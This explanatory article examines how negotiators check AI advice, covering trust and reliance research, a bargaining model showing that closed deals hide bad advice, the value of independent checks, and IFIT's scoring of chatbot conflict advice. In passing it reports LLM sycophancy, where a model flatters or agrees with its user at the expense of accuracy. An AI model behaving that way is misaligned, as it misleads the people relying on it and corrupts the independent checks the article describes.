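# How decision-makers check AI advice in consequential negotiations

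## AI advice in negotiation, and the difference between trusting it and checking it

AI advice in negotiation is information, analysis or wording that a negotiator gets from an artificial intelligence system and is free to ignore. In most of the research the adviser is a large language model (LLM), an AI system, such as ChatGPT, that is trained on text and can answer questions and write drafts in ordinary language. Negotiators in business, diplomacy and humanitarian work now consult such systems. *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations*, a business school article from INSEAD Knowledge, lists some uses in preparation: gathering market information, advising on best practice and playing the other side in a rehearsal. The article also warns that the advice "can be generic" and the information "can be wrong". Generic advice can be accurate and still not be relevant to the negotiation, so validation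 means checking a particular piece of advice for both accuracy and relevance before acting on it.

### What a deal is worth to each side

Suppose a printing firm is negotiating with a buyer over a used press, and its best other offer is €50,000 from a dealer. Selling to the dealer is the firm's best alternative, meaning what it will do if it makes no deal with this buyer. The best alternative sets the firm's reservation value, the worst terms it would accept, at a price of €50,000. The buyer can get an equivalent press elsewhere for €65,000, so that is the buyer's reservation value. The joint surplus, the total gain that a deal creates for all parties over having no deal, is the difference of €15,000. At a price of €60,000, the seller gains €10,000 and the buyer gains €5,000.

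In *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching note, Rowe calls the distance between the two sides' reservation values the bargaining range. If the range is negative, the parties won't settle unless at least one reservation value changes. Sebenius writes in *BATNAs in negotiation* that a deal requires each side to prefer it to its own best alternative.

Bad advice can enter at this early stage. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *reservation price*, gives three steps for finding a best alternative: list the plausible alternatives, estimate what each is worth, and choose the best. If an AI system wrongly reports that presses of this model fetch €70,000 at auction, and the seller believes it, the seller will refuse every price the buyer could accept, and the surplus will be lost. A seller who underestimates the alternative, for example by wrongly concluding that the dealer will back out,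 may accept €45,000 and end up worse off than with no deal.

In this example, the price only divides the surplus. If the talks also cover delivery, maintenance or credit, the terms can change the size of the surplus, so poor advice to one side can leave both worse off.

### Four kinds of advice

Statements of fact are the simplest kind of advice, such as that a press model's service life is fifteen years or that an export licence takes six weeks. Somebody can usually look up whether such a statement is accurate. It is relevant if it applies to this press, in this country, at this date. A correct service life for a lightly used machine may not help much in pricing a worn one.

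In *reservation point*, Harvard's Program on Negotiation advises negotiators to estimate the counterpart's best alternative, target and reservation value as well as their own. An AI system that has never seen the buyer's accounts can only infer the buyer's position. A numerical estimate is more accurate the closer it is to the true value. A probability is harder to judge. A claim that the buyer is 70% likely to have a second supplier is consistent with either answer, and only a long run of such claims can show whether the percentages are reliable. An estimate is relevant if it rests on information about this buyer, rather than buyers in general, and could change what the seller does.

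A recommended move, such as opening at €72,000 or letting the buyer speak first, can't be checked by looking up a fact. A workable standard is to call a move accurate if, given what anyone could have known at the time, it was likely to produce a better result than the other moves available. A move that meets this standard will sometimes fail, and one that doesn't will sometimes succeed. A move is relevant if it fits the party's goals. An aggressive opening may raise the price of the press and still be poor advice for a firm that hopes to sell the same buyer ink for ten years.

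Finally, draft text is accurate if it expresses what the parties agreed and has the effect the negotiator expects. A clause that makes payment due thirty days after delivery is inaccurate if the parties agreed on thirty days after installation. Draft text is relevant if it covers the matters in this deal and includes nothing carried over from another. Drafts often contain the other kinds of advice too. For example, a letter may state a market price, assume a figure for the buyer's budget and make an offer, and each of these needs its own check.

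### Trust, reliance and validation

The standard account of trust in machines, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), predates LLMs. It reviews research on people working with automatic equipment, and its subtitle, "Designing for appropriate reliance", supplied a phrase that the field still uses. The review starts from two opposite failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefit. With advice, the corresponding errors are overreliance, which is following wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

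Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour: how far the person acts on the advice. Beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and that intention may lead to action, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence can also affect what the person does. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A negotiator with ten minutes left before a session may use an AI summary that she doubts, because she has nothing else. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, the definition used in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). Lee and See object that treating trust as an intention confuses its effect with the effects of other factors, such as workload. Their definition also lets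 a researcher measure trust with a questionnaire, measure reliance by observing behaviour, and compare the two.

People's stated trust in AI only loosely matches how they use its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves over 80% of the variation unexplained. The gap was starker in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), where participants' preference for AI advice made no difference to their final charity donations, which did not differ from those of people who received no advice. This may be partly because the human and AI advisers recommended almost the same sum, about £36. Even so, a negotiator's statement that she does or does not trust AI is weak evidence of how she uses its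 advice.

Validation, as distinct from trust, is the act of checking a particular piece of advice. People can trust an adviser and still check its advice, or distrust it and skip the check. Psychologists call the habit of adopting automated advice without independent verification automation bias. Research reviewed in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) finds that people are especially likely to skip verification when their minds are already busy, as they presumably are in most bargaining sessions. LLMs also give fluent explanations that make their answers more credible. Reading such an explanation is a poor substitute for an independent check, because the same system produced both the answer and the explanation. People who agree with an AI's conclusion may also examine its reasoning less, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes. An LLM can produce that agreement through sycophancy,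 its tendency to agree with its user or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

Calibrated trust, in Lee and See's sense, matches how often the adviser is right on that kind of question. They also describe trust's resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor if an adviser goes from being right half the time to nearly always being right and the user's trust hardly changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A negotiator whose trust has high specificity might accept an AI system's figures for customs tariffs but doubt its estimate of the buyer's budget, and might trust the system less when the talks turn to a subject on which it has no information.

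Calibrated confidence, by contrast, is a property of the adviser. When a well-calibrated adviser gives 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. A user may still ignore those percentages, or may reach calibrated trust in an overconfident adviser by learning to discount its stated confidence.

Trust can also match an adviser's accuracy by luck. Justified trust rests on evidence that the adviser is reliable. Lee and See give three bases for such trust: performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). Fluent advice is little evidence of any of these, and one successful deal is only a little evidence of performance.

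### Measuring how far people follow advice

Most of the measurement comes from the judge-adviser experiment, in which one person, the judge, makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked thirty students for the dates of fifteen historical events. A computer then repeated each question and showed the student's first answer beside one drawn at random from fifty that other people had given earlier. Students could revise their answers, and earned a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

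The usual result is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, 1 means that the judge adopted it fully, and 0.5 means that the judge settled halfway between the advice and their own first estimate. For example, the seller of the press first guesses that the buyer will pay at most €60,000. The AI system estimates €80,000, and the seller settles on €75,000. The weight is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75.

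Whether a weight of 0.75 was too high depends on the buyer's real limit, which is not in the formula. The limit was €65,000, so the advice raised the seller's error from €5,000 to €10,000, and a seller who now holds out for €75,000 will lose the sale. A weight of 0.25 would have been exactly right. Had the limit been €78,000, a weight of 0.75 would have cut the error from €18,000 to €3,000. A high weight helps when the advice is much more accurate than the judge's own estimate and does harm when it is much less accurate.

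Researchers often treat 0.5 as the sensible weight, and Yaniv's sample question illustrates why. The first answer was 1905 and the advice 1830; the canal opened in 1869. Both were wrong by more than 35 years, in opposite directions, and their average misses by less than two. In practice the students gave advice a mean weight of only 0.27, which improved their accuracy by less than it could have. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion and cannot see the adviser's. (An LLM supplies reasons at length, sound or not, so this brake may be weaker with AI.)

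Averaging two estimates works best when they are about equally good and independent of each other. Students advising students roughly meet these conditions, but a negotiator and an AI system may not. The system may be far better than the negotiator on tariff law and no better than a guess on the buyer's limit. If she includes her own figure in the question, a sycophantic system will move its answer towards that figure, so the two estimates will not be independent. In these cases, a weight of 0.5 is not a valid standard for how much she should rely on the advice.

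People respond to how an adviser is described, even though the description may be false. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. When the description was neutral, people also took more advice on subjective and uncertain matters than on objective ones. If negotiators behave the same way, they will rely on AI most when judging the other side, where its advice is hardest to check.

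The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it swings wildly when the two are close. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excluded rounds with small gaps and limited every ratio to the range from 0 to 1, which gave weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A calculation that counted rounds with wide gaps more heavily put the human expert at 0.55. Small differences between studies may therefore come from how the weight was calculated.

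Much advice is not numerical. When people choose between options, researchers measure how often they abandon their first answer for the adviser's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the "switch fraction". *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to conversation. Participants answered thirty questions with two options each, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again.

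### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Once somebody knows whether the advice was right, each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

A study can mislead if it reports responses to only right advice or only wrong advice. For example, a warning label may make people reject more wrong advice but also more right advice, and it will look successful if the study reports only the first effect.

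The table leaves out what the person would have done alone. If a seller has already decided to open at €72,000 and an AI system then recommends the same price, the case is counted in the top left cell even though the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used a newer approach, which considers the person's first answer and looks at cases where the person and the AI disagree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both errors this way among teams in a question-answering game. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right. The rate at which they were misled rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

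Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a deeper objection, that the four-cell table doesn't separate how much a person relies on AI from how well the person chooses when to rely on it. Suppose a negotiator and her AI system disagree on ten yes-or-no questions and the system is right on six. If she always follows it, she gets six right. If she follows it on six questions chosen at random, she relies on it exactly as often as it is right, but she can expect only about five right answers. If she follows it only on the six it got right, she gets all ten. Guo and colleagues call the loss from relying too much or too little "reliance loss", and the loss from choosing the wrong occasions "discrimination loss". They measure both in payoffs, against the best that a rational person could do with the same information. By that standard, following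 a source that is right nine times in ten can be sensible even when its advice turns out to be wrong, which the table records as overreliance.

Both methods require knowing whether the advice was correct. Experimenters know this because they choose the questions. Negotiators often have no source other than the adviser from which to learn it afterwards, so they lack what is called ground-truth feedback.

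### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what a negotiator could infer from an outcome under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Tests of the advice measure how accurate or well judged it is, but not what people would do with it. Controlled experiments can show that changing the adviser or the procedure changes reliance, but their weakness is realism. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and seven used a simulated AI. Interviews and surveys of working negotiators record the checks they say they make, which may differ from the checks they do make. Case reports can trace a single error into an agreement, but they give no error rate because unnoticed errors go unreported.

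## Theory: why a finished deal says little about the quality of the advice

A negotiator can check some advice before she agrees to a deal, some only afterwards and some never. Statements of fact are the easiest to check in advance. If an AI system reports that a plot of land has planning permission for twelve houses, the buyer can read the permission in the planning register. Draft text is nearly as easy to check, since the negotiator can compare its dates, sums and conditions with her notes of what the parties agreed. In both cases, the evidence she needs is available before the deal and does not come from the adviser.

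Other advice is about the future. If an AI system predicts that the council will approve an access road by June, the buyer may have to wait until June to find out whether it was right. A clause may not be tested until a payment is late or a court interprets it, and if neither happens, nobody learns whether it works as intended. Advice about the seller's position is even harder to check. Past sales and people who know him can give the buyer some evidence beforehand about the lowest price he would accept, but he keeps that limit private. He has little reason to disclose it after signing, and if he does name a figure, he may choose one to please her.

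A negotiator can never fully test a recommended move, because that would mean comparing the outcome with the move to the outcome without it, and only one of them happens. A buyer who opens at €70,000 on an AI system's advice and pays €78,000 will never observe the price that an opening of €60,000 would have produced. One outcome also cannot show whether a single probability estimate was accurate. The buyer can, however, check beforehand whether the facts behind the recommendation are correct and whether it fits her goals.

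A deal that closes at a good price is unreliable evidence that the advice was sound, as a small model shows. Decision-makers may still be tempted to judge the advice by the result when they have no direct way to test it.

### One buyer, one offer

A developer values a plot of land at €100,000 and can make one final offer. The seller accepts any offer at or above his reservation value, which the developer doesn't know. She knows that there are two types of seller. A "low" seller's reservation value is equally likely to be anywhere between €60,000 and €80,000, and a "high" seller's anywhere between €80,000 and €100,000. An AI system tells her which type she is facing.

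Against a high seller, an offer of p succeeds with probability (p − 80)/20 and leaves the buyer a gain of 100 − p. Her expected gain is therefore (100 − p)(p − 80)/20, which is greatest at p = 90. Half of high sellers accept that offer and she gains 10 from each, for an average of 5. Against a low seller, her expected gain is (100 − p)(p − 60)/20 for offers up to 80, and it rises until p = 80. Every low seller accepts that offer and she gains 20, so a higher offer would only reduce her gain.

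If she believes the AI system's report, she offers 90 when it is "high" and 80 when it is "low". There are four possible cases.

| AI report | True type | Offer | Seller's response | Average gain | Average gain from the best offer to this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 90 | Half accept | 5 | 5 |
| High | Low | 90 | All accept | 10 | 20 |
| Low | Low | 80 | All accept | 20 | 20 |
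| Low | High | 80 | All refuse | 0 | 5 |

A wrong "high" report makes her pay 90 when 80 would have been enough. She loses 10, but she doesn't notice the error because the seller accepts and she records a gain of 10. A wrong "low" report makes her offer fail, which costs her half as much: 5, the average gain she could have expected from offering 90. She discovers this error at once, because a low seller would have accepted.

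A closed deal can even make it less likely that the advice was right. Suppose that "high" reports are right 80% of the time and that she offers 90 after each of 100 such reports. Twenty of the sellers are actually low, and all of them accept. Of the 80 high sellers, 40 accept. She closes 60 deals, 20 of which followed wrong advice. Once a seller has accepted, the probability that the report was right therefore falls from 80% to 67%. The 40 refusals all came from high sellers, so a refusal proves that the report was right. A developer would therefore be wrong to count each signed contract in the adviser's favour and each failed bid against it.

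### Selective feedback between people

Larrick and Wu (2007), in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, found the same one-sided correction, which they call asymmetric disconfirmation, in what bargainers believe about each other. A buyer who underestimates the seller's limit bids too low, the seller refuses, and the buyer revises the estimate. A buyer who overestimates the limit makes a generous bid, the seller accepts, and the buyer keeps the estimate. An estimate inside the bargaining range therefore tends to be self-fulfilling, because the buyer acts on it and gets a deal consistent with it, whereas the buyer gets strong evidence against an estimate outside the range.

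*Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (Medical Xpress, 2007) describes three experiments with groups of 156 to 266 business students at the University of Chicago. Some students played buyers for a motorcycle manufacturer and others played sellers for a parts supplier, and they bargained for 45 minutes over the price of the parts. The first two experiments varied either the size of the bargaining range or what each side expected the other's limit to be. The third offered cash for accurate estimates of that limit. Afterward, students believed they had captured, on average, between 56% and 72% of the surplus, while the true average was 50%.

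The students' average share had to be 50%, whatever their skill, because the buyer's and seller's shares in any deal add up to 100%. But both sides of a typical deal thought they had won, because both underestimated the surplus. This bias also appeared when accuracy was rewarded, so careless guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A used-car example from Medical Xpress shows how this happens. Joe will pay up to $1,900, the seller will take as little as $1,500, and after much haggling they settle on $1,700. Joe concludes that the seller's limit was close to $1,700. He paid $200 less than his own limit, so he thinks he got most of the surplus. In fact the surplus was $400, and he and the seller each got $200.

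This can happen even when buyers' first guesses are unbiased. Suppose a seller's true limit is 70, half of all buyers guess 60 and the other half guess 80, so the average guess is right. Buyers who guessed 60 bid about that much, are refused and, if they learn perfectly, raise their estimate to 70. Those who guessed 80 bid 80, get the land and keep their estimate. The average belief is now 75. Larrick and Wu also conclude that one-sided correction can bias a population whose first impressions were accurate on average.

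Their experiments involved no AI. But a seller responds to a bid without knowing where the buyer's estimate came from, so his answers should filter an AI system's estimates in the same way as the buyer's own. The experiments were also simple, with students negotiating a single price under limits that the experimenters had assigned. These limits made the bias measurable, since outside the laboratory nobody could have said what the true surplus was.

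Bad advice may be harder to detect when a deal has several terms. According to the Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think*, Larrick and Wu speculate that negotiators also overestimate how many of the mutually beneficial trades they have found. If an AI system fails to suggest swapping a faster payment for a lower price, and neither side proposes it, both may still be satisfied with the deal. *Judgmental Biases in Conflict Resolution and How to Overcome Them* argues that mistaken beliefs are hard to correct during the talks because negotiators find them difficult to monitor, and that intervention by a third party, such as a mediator, does not guarantee that they will be corrected.

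### Why more deals may not help

Experience corrects many kinds of misjudgement, but only if the feedback is representative. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His forecasts kept coming true because his hands were spreading the disease. Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" when the cases people learn from match the cases they must later judge, apart from random error, and "wicked" when the two differ systematically.

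One wicked environment on their list closely resembles the developer's. A manager sees when an employee falls short of a task, but not how much more the employee could have done after finishing it. Hogarth and colleagues call the resulting error censorship bias. An accepted offer of 90 is censored in the same sense, because it shows that the seller's limit was at most 90 but not whether it was 89 or 62. A larger sample reduces random error, but they point out that it may not help when the mismatch is systematic.

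The developer's own records would mislead her in this way. Suppose she consults the AI system in 100 negotiations, half with high sellers and half with low, and it identifies each type correctly 80% of the time. It reports "high" 50 times and "low" 50 times, and 10 of each are wrong. If she counts only the errors she discovers, she counts the 10 failed offers of 80 but none of the 10 overpayments. She concludes that the system is right 90% of the time and that its "high" reports are never wrong, and another hundred deals would only make her more confident in both conclusions.

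A developer who understood the filter could learn more about the adviser from how often sellers accepted her offers. Sellers would accept 50% of her offers of 90 if "high" reports were always right, and 60% if the reports were right 80% of the time. But she would need roughly 150 to 200 comparable deals to tell 60% from 50% by the usual statistical standards, and she would need to know the distribution of sellers' limits. Few negotiators have that many comparable deals or know that distribution.

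Psychologists disagree about how well people cope with selective feedback. *Constructivist Coding* reports that people who learned a simple decision task from selective and biased feedback performed no worse for it. They reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general, rather than just recording the outcomes they saw. This suggests that a negotiator who knows how her feedback is selected may be able to allow for it. But she first has to notice that some of it is missing, and people in the four experiments in *Unable to Tell Kind from Wicked Environments* (2018) were insensitive to the value of feedback on their outcomes. A negotiation is also much less transparent than a simple laboratory task. Other experimenters have withheld feedback from people using an AI adviser, which is a closer test.

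Visible errors can also mislead people. In the "hot stove" effect, one of Hogarth and colleagues' examples, a person avoids an option after one bad result and so never collects the evidence that would correct the impression. A developer who loses a plot after a "low" report may stop believing such reports. In the model, "low" reports are right exactly as often as "high" ones, so she would be rejecting good advice because its errors are easier to see.

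Sellers do sometimes give clues that they would have accepted less. *First Offers in Negotiations* cites an experiment by Galinsky and colleagues in which negotiators whose first offer was accepted at once began, without prompting, to imagine how the negotiation might have gone differently. They had reason to, because a seller with a limit of 62 is more likely to accept 90 immediately than a seller with a limit of 89. But a seller who knows this can hide the clue by waiting a day before replying. In Chicago Booth Review's *Is Donald Trump a Good Negotiator*, George Wu answers the title question by saying that Trump himself could not know for sure.

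Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating a kind environment. When they let people experience simulated sequences of outcomes from problems that most people get wrong, the participants' judgements became quite accurate. A negotiator could do something similar by asking an AI system about old deals in which the other side's limit later came to light, or by giving it practice cases with assigned limits. The results would apply to the next negotiation only as far as these cases resemble it.

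### What a check is worth

Suppose that the developer has somehow learned that "high" reports are right 80% of the time. She has just received one. If she offers 90 anyway, she gains 5 on average from the 80% of sellers who really are high, and 10 from the 20% who are low:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6

She can improve on this by allowing for the error rate. An offer of p between 80 and 100 now succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8(p − 80)/20, because the low sellers all accept. Her expected gain is that probability times 100 − p, which is greatest at p = 87.5. Half of the sellers accept this offer and she gains 12.5 from each, so she averages 6.25 per offer. Bidding less loses her some high sellers but saves her 2.5 on everyone who still accepts.

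Alternatively, she can check the report before bidding. Perhaps a land agent can tell her for certain whether the seller is high or low. If he is high, she offers 90 and gains 5 on average. If he turns out to be low, she offers 80 and gains 20:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8

Calibrated trust is therefore worth 0.25 to her, and the check is worth a further 1.75. The check adds much more because without it she knows that one "high" report in five is wrong, but not which one. She has to lower every offer a little, so she offers slightly too little to the high sellers and much too much to the low ones, whereas with the check she can make the right offer to each.

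A check is generally worth buying when it adds more to the expected gain than it costs. The answer is worth €1,750 to the developer, so she should pay the agent €1,000 for it but not €3,000. If every figure in the deal were ten times larger, the check would be worth ten times as much. Besides the fee, she should weigh against the check the time it takes, the delay and anything her enquiries might reveal to the seller or rival bidders.

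A check that cannot change the buyer's decision adds nothing. If her board has capped the bid at 80, she will offer 80 whatever the agent reports, because a low seller will accept it and a high seller would refuse any bid she is allowed to make. The value of a check also depends on how good the adviser is, as the following table shows for a "high" report.

| "High" reports that are right | Gain from offering 90 | Best offer without a check | Gain from that offer | Gain after a perfect check |
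|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.00 | 83.3 | 8.33 | 11.00 |
| 80% | 6.00 | 87.5 | 6.25 | 8.00 |
| 90% | 5.50 | 88.9 | 5.56 | 6.50 |
| 95% | 5.25 | 89.5 | 5.26 | 5.75 |

The gains fall as accuracy rises because "high" is bad news for a buyer, and the news is more likely to be true when the report is more reliable. With an adviser that is right 60% of the time, calibrated trust adds 1.33 and the check adds 2.67 more. At 95%, calibrated trust adds about 0.01 and the check adds 0.49. In this model, then, as the adviser improves, calibrating trust loses almost all its value well before checking does.

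Her incentive to check also differs between the two reports. When the system reports "low" and is right 80% of the time, her best offer is still 80, which earns 0.8 × 20, or 16. A perfect check raises this to 17, because in the one case in five where the seller is high she can offer 90 and gain 5 on average. The check is worth 1 after a "low" report and 1.75 after a "high" one. She should therefore be willing to pay more to check "high" reports, whose errors she never discovers, although her experience of failed bids would probably lead her to check "low" ones.

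The advice is still useful even when unchecked. If the two types of seller are equally common and she has no advice, her best strategy is to offer 80 every time, which earns 10 on average. Taking the AI system's advice at face value earns 11, discounting its "high" reports earns just over 11.1, and a perfect check every time earns 12.5.

Real checks vary more in difficulty than those in the model. Looking up a planning permission may take five minutes, while finding out a seller's limit may take weeks or be impossible. A negotiator who follows the rule will check most of the facts and leave many judgements about the other side unchecked. Her remaining errors will mostly be in those judgements, even if she has behaved sensibly.

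### If the buyer can make another offer

Suppose the developer can now make two offers instead of one, and the seller accepts the first that meets his limit. After a wrong "low" report, she offers 80, the seller refuses, and she offers 90, so the error now only delays the deal.

She can also use the opening offer to test a "high" report. She opens at 80, and the 20% of sellers who are low accept, which gains her 20 from each. She then offers the rest 90, and half of them accept. Her average gain is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8, the same as with the perfect check, without paying an agent. But she gets this gain only if she is willing to doubt the report. If she trusts it and opens at 90, a low seller accepts immediately and no second offer follows.

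The test also fails if the seller thinks ahead. A seller with a low limit of 70 gains 10 by accepting 80 and 20 by waiting for 90. If he expects a better offer, he will refuse the first one, and his refusal will no longer show that his limit is high.

*Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining* studies the reverse of this problem, in which a seller makes repeated price offers to a buyer whose valuation the seller doesn't know. The predicted price depends heavily on whether the buyer has an outside option, even a tiny one, that would end the talks. Without one, the buyers who remain after each refusal tend to have low valuations, so the seller cuts the price. Buyers foresee the cut and wait for it, so the seller ends up charging close to the lowest price from the start. With an outside option, buyers who have little to gain leave. Those who stay have higher valuations, so the seller can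 hold the price.

For the developer, the roles are reversed. If sellers lose nothing by waiting, they will hold out for her next offer, and she will learn little from a low opening offer. If they have another bidder, those with little to gain from her will leave, so a seller who refuses her offer but keeps talking may well have a low limit. Repeated offers are a useful check only when the seller doubts that a better one is coming. They did not remove the bias in Larrick and Wu's experiments, where the students had 45 minutes to trade offers.

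### Why a check has to be independent

Unlike the land agent in the example, who was always right, most sources make mistakes. The value of an imperfect source depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the adviser.

A developer who starts from even odds that the seller is high or low might consult two sources that are each right 80% of the time. If the sources' errors are independent, then in 100 cases both will be right in 64 (0.8 × 0.8), both will be wrong in 4 (0.2 × 0.2), and they will disagree in 32. They agree in 68 cases and are right in 64 of those, so agreement raises the probability of a correct answer from 80% to 94%. If they disagree, the developer is back to even odds.

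If the sources share all their errors, they agree in all 100 cases and are right in 80. Their agreement therefore leaves the probability at 80%, the same as with the first source alone.

When two sources overlap in half of the cases, more than half of the improvement that full independence would give is lost. Suppose that the second source repeats the first in half of the cases and judges independently in the rest. Both are then right in 72 cases out of 100 and both wrong in 12, so when they agree, they are correct 86% of the time.

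The same arithmetic applies to the developer's gains. After a "high" report that is 80% reliable, a second source that is also right 80% of the time and independent of the AI system adds 0.56 to her expected gain, about a third of what the perfect check added. If the second source repeats the system half of the time, it adds 0.25, and if it shares all the system's errors, it adds nothing. A local informant who is right only 70% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the system's, adds 0.19, which is more than she gains from an 80% reliable source that shares all the system's errors.

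A check that only looks independent can leave her worse off than no check. If two sources make the same errors and she takes their agreement to mean they are 94% likely to be right, her best offer appears to be about 89.4 instead of 87.5. The true probability is still 80%, so her expected gain at that offer is 6.11, even before subtracting what she paid for the second opinion. With a single report, discounted for its possible error, her expected gain would have been 6.25.

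Shared errors have many ordinary causes. Asking the same AI system again, or asking it to review its own answer, leaves in place whatever gap in its information caused the first mistake. Two systems from different companies may have learned from the same web pages, and researchers have measured how much such systems' errors overlap. A colleague who reads the AI system's estimate before giving her own is no longer an independent source. A search of published articles can also fail if the articles all rely on the same mistaken press release. The decision-maker will usually learn more from a source that got its information another way, such as a land register, a recent invoice or someone who has bargained with this seller before.

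## Testing the advice itself: expert scoring, audits and forecasts

In the land example, the value of a check depended on how often the AI system's reports were right, which the example assumed was 80% of the time. Researchers try to find out how good real advice is by putting questions to AI systems directly, with no negotiator present, and judging the answers. They can ask experts to score each answer against professional standards, which measures how far the advice meets those standards. They can also audit a system by changing one detail of a question to see whether the answer changes, which measures how consistent the advice is. If the question is about a future event, they can compare the prediction with what happened, and only this method gives an accuracy rate.

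### Expert scores for conflict advice

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a non-governmental organisation that works on negotiation in fragile states, has scored AI advice on armed conflict in two successive years. The first study, *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025), turned three situations from IFIT's work in Syria, Sudan and Mexico into requests for advice. On 26 June 2025, it put them to six AI systems that anyone could use free of charge. The dataset IFIT later released lists the versions as GPT-4o for ChatGPT, Sonnet for Claude, 2.5 Flash for Gemini, version 3 for both Grok and DeepSeek, and Le Chat for Mistral.

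Two independent five-person teams of IFIT researchers scored the eighteen answers on ten dimensions, such as whether the answer included questions about the user's goals, questions about the context and warnings of risks. A "strong yes" earned 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5, so the total could range from −50 to 100. (IFIT's web page for the study gives the scale as 0 to 10, but the dataset and the press release include the negative score.) The pass mark is 50, the total for a plain "yes" on every dimension.

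The average total in 2025 was 26.7. According to IFIT's press release *From Prompt to Peace* (2025), the systems scored highest on favouring local approaches (5.7 out of 10) and lowest on asking about the user's goals (0.1) and context (0.2). The only question several systems asked was whether the user would like a draft statement or manifesto. One advised a user to contact Arab, Christian and Turkmen community leaders in Aleppo without asking whether that would be safe. Another urged a civic leader in a conflict zone to "stay visible, organised, and persistent" and did not mention that this could get the person killed.

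IFIT repeated the test a year later with the same three scenarios and the current versions of the same six systems. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (IFIT, 2026) reports that the average rose to 37.1 but no system passed. *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*, by Bussemaker and Freeman, describes a retest of the 2025 versions that IFIT ran between the two studies. In the retest, IFIT put one paragraph before the Syria and Mexico requests, instructing the system to follow basic conflict resolution practices before it offered advice. This table gives all three sets of scores.

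| System | 2025 | 2025 with added paragraph | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 59.7 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | below 50 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | below 50 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 50.3 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | below 50 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | below 50 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | about 44 | 37.1 |

### What the scores measure

The rubric measures professional caution more directly than correctness. An answer earns points for asking about the user's safety and for listing what could go wrong. There were no outcomes to compare the recommendations with, since the requests were tests and no one acted on the replies. IFIT's campaign also emphasizes caution, and wants developers to "hard-code caution to a much higher degree".

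Caution does affect the quality of advice, though. Contacting community leaders in Aleppo may be sensible for one user and fatal for another, and a system can't determine which user it is advising without asking questions. But an answer that asks every question on the list and then recommends a foolish plan could still score fairly well, while a sound plan with no questions or warnings would probably fail.

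Even without the two dimensions on goals and context, the 2025 average on the other eight was only about 3.3 out of 10, below the score for a "yes", so missing questions do not fully explain the low scores.

IFIT removed the systems' names and shuffled the answers, so raters could not easily mark down a company they disliked, although some systems have a recognisable style. The raters did know they were reading AI advice, because all eighteen answers came from AI systems. IFIT says any human mediator would consider the missing questions essential, but the study included no human answers, so it did not measure how well a mediator would have answered the same short request.

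Neither the press releases nor the dataset's description includes a measure of agreement between the two teams of raters. Each system's total is based on only thirty items (ten dimensions in each of three scenarios), so disagreements over a few items could matter. If the scenarios count equally, changing one item from "no" to "yes" adds 1.7 points. ChatGPT's 2026 score was 3 points below the pass mark, or about two such changes, and Claude and Grok were half a point apart. The ranking could therefore change if a few items were rated differently. The rise in the average is more reliable because it is based on 180 items and five of the six systems improved.

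Part of that rise may still come from training on the test itself. IFIT published its first report in July 2025 and in December released the scenarios, the scoring dimensions and all the answers as open data. Companies train their systems on large amounts of public text, which may have included this data for some of the 2026 versions. New scenarios would have avoided this problem but made results from different years less directly comparable.

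### What one paragraph of instructions can change

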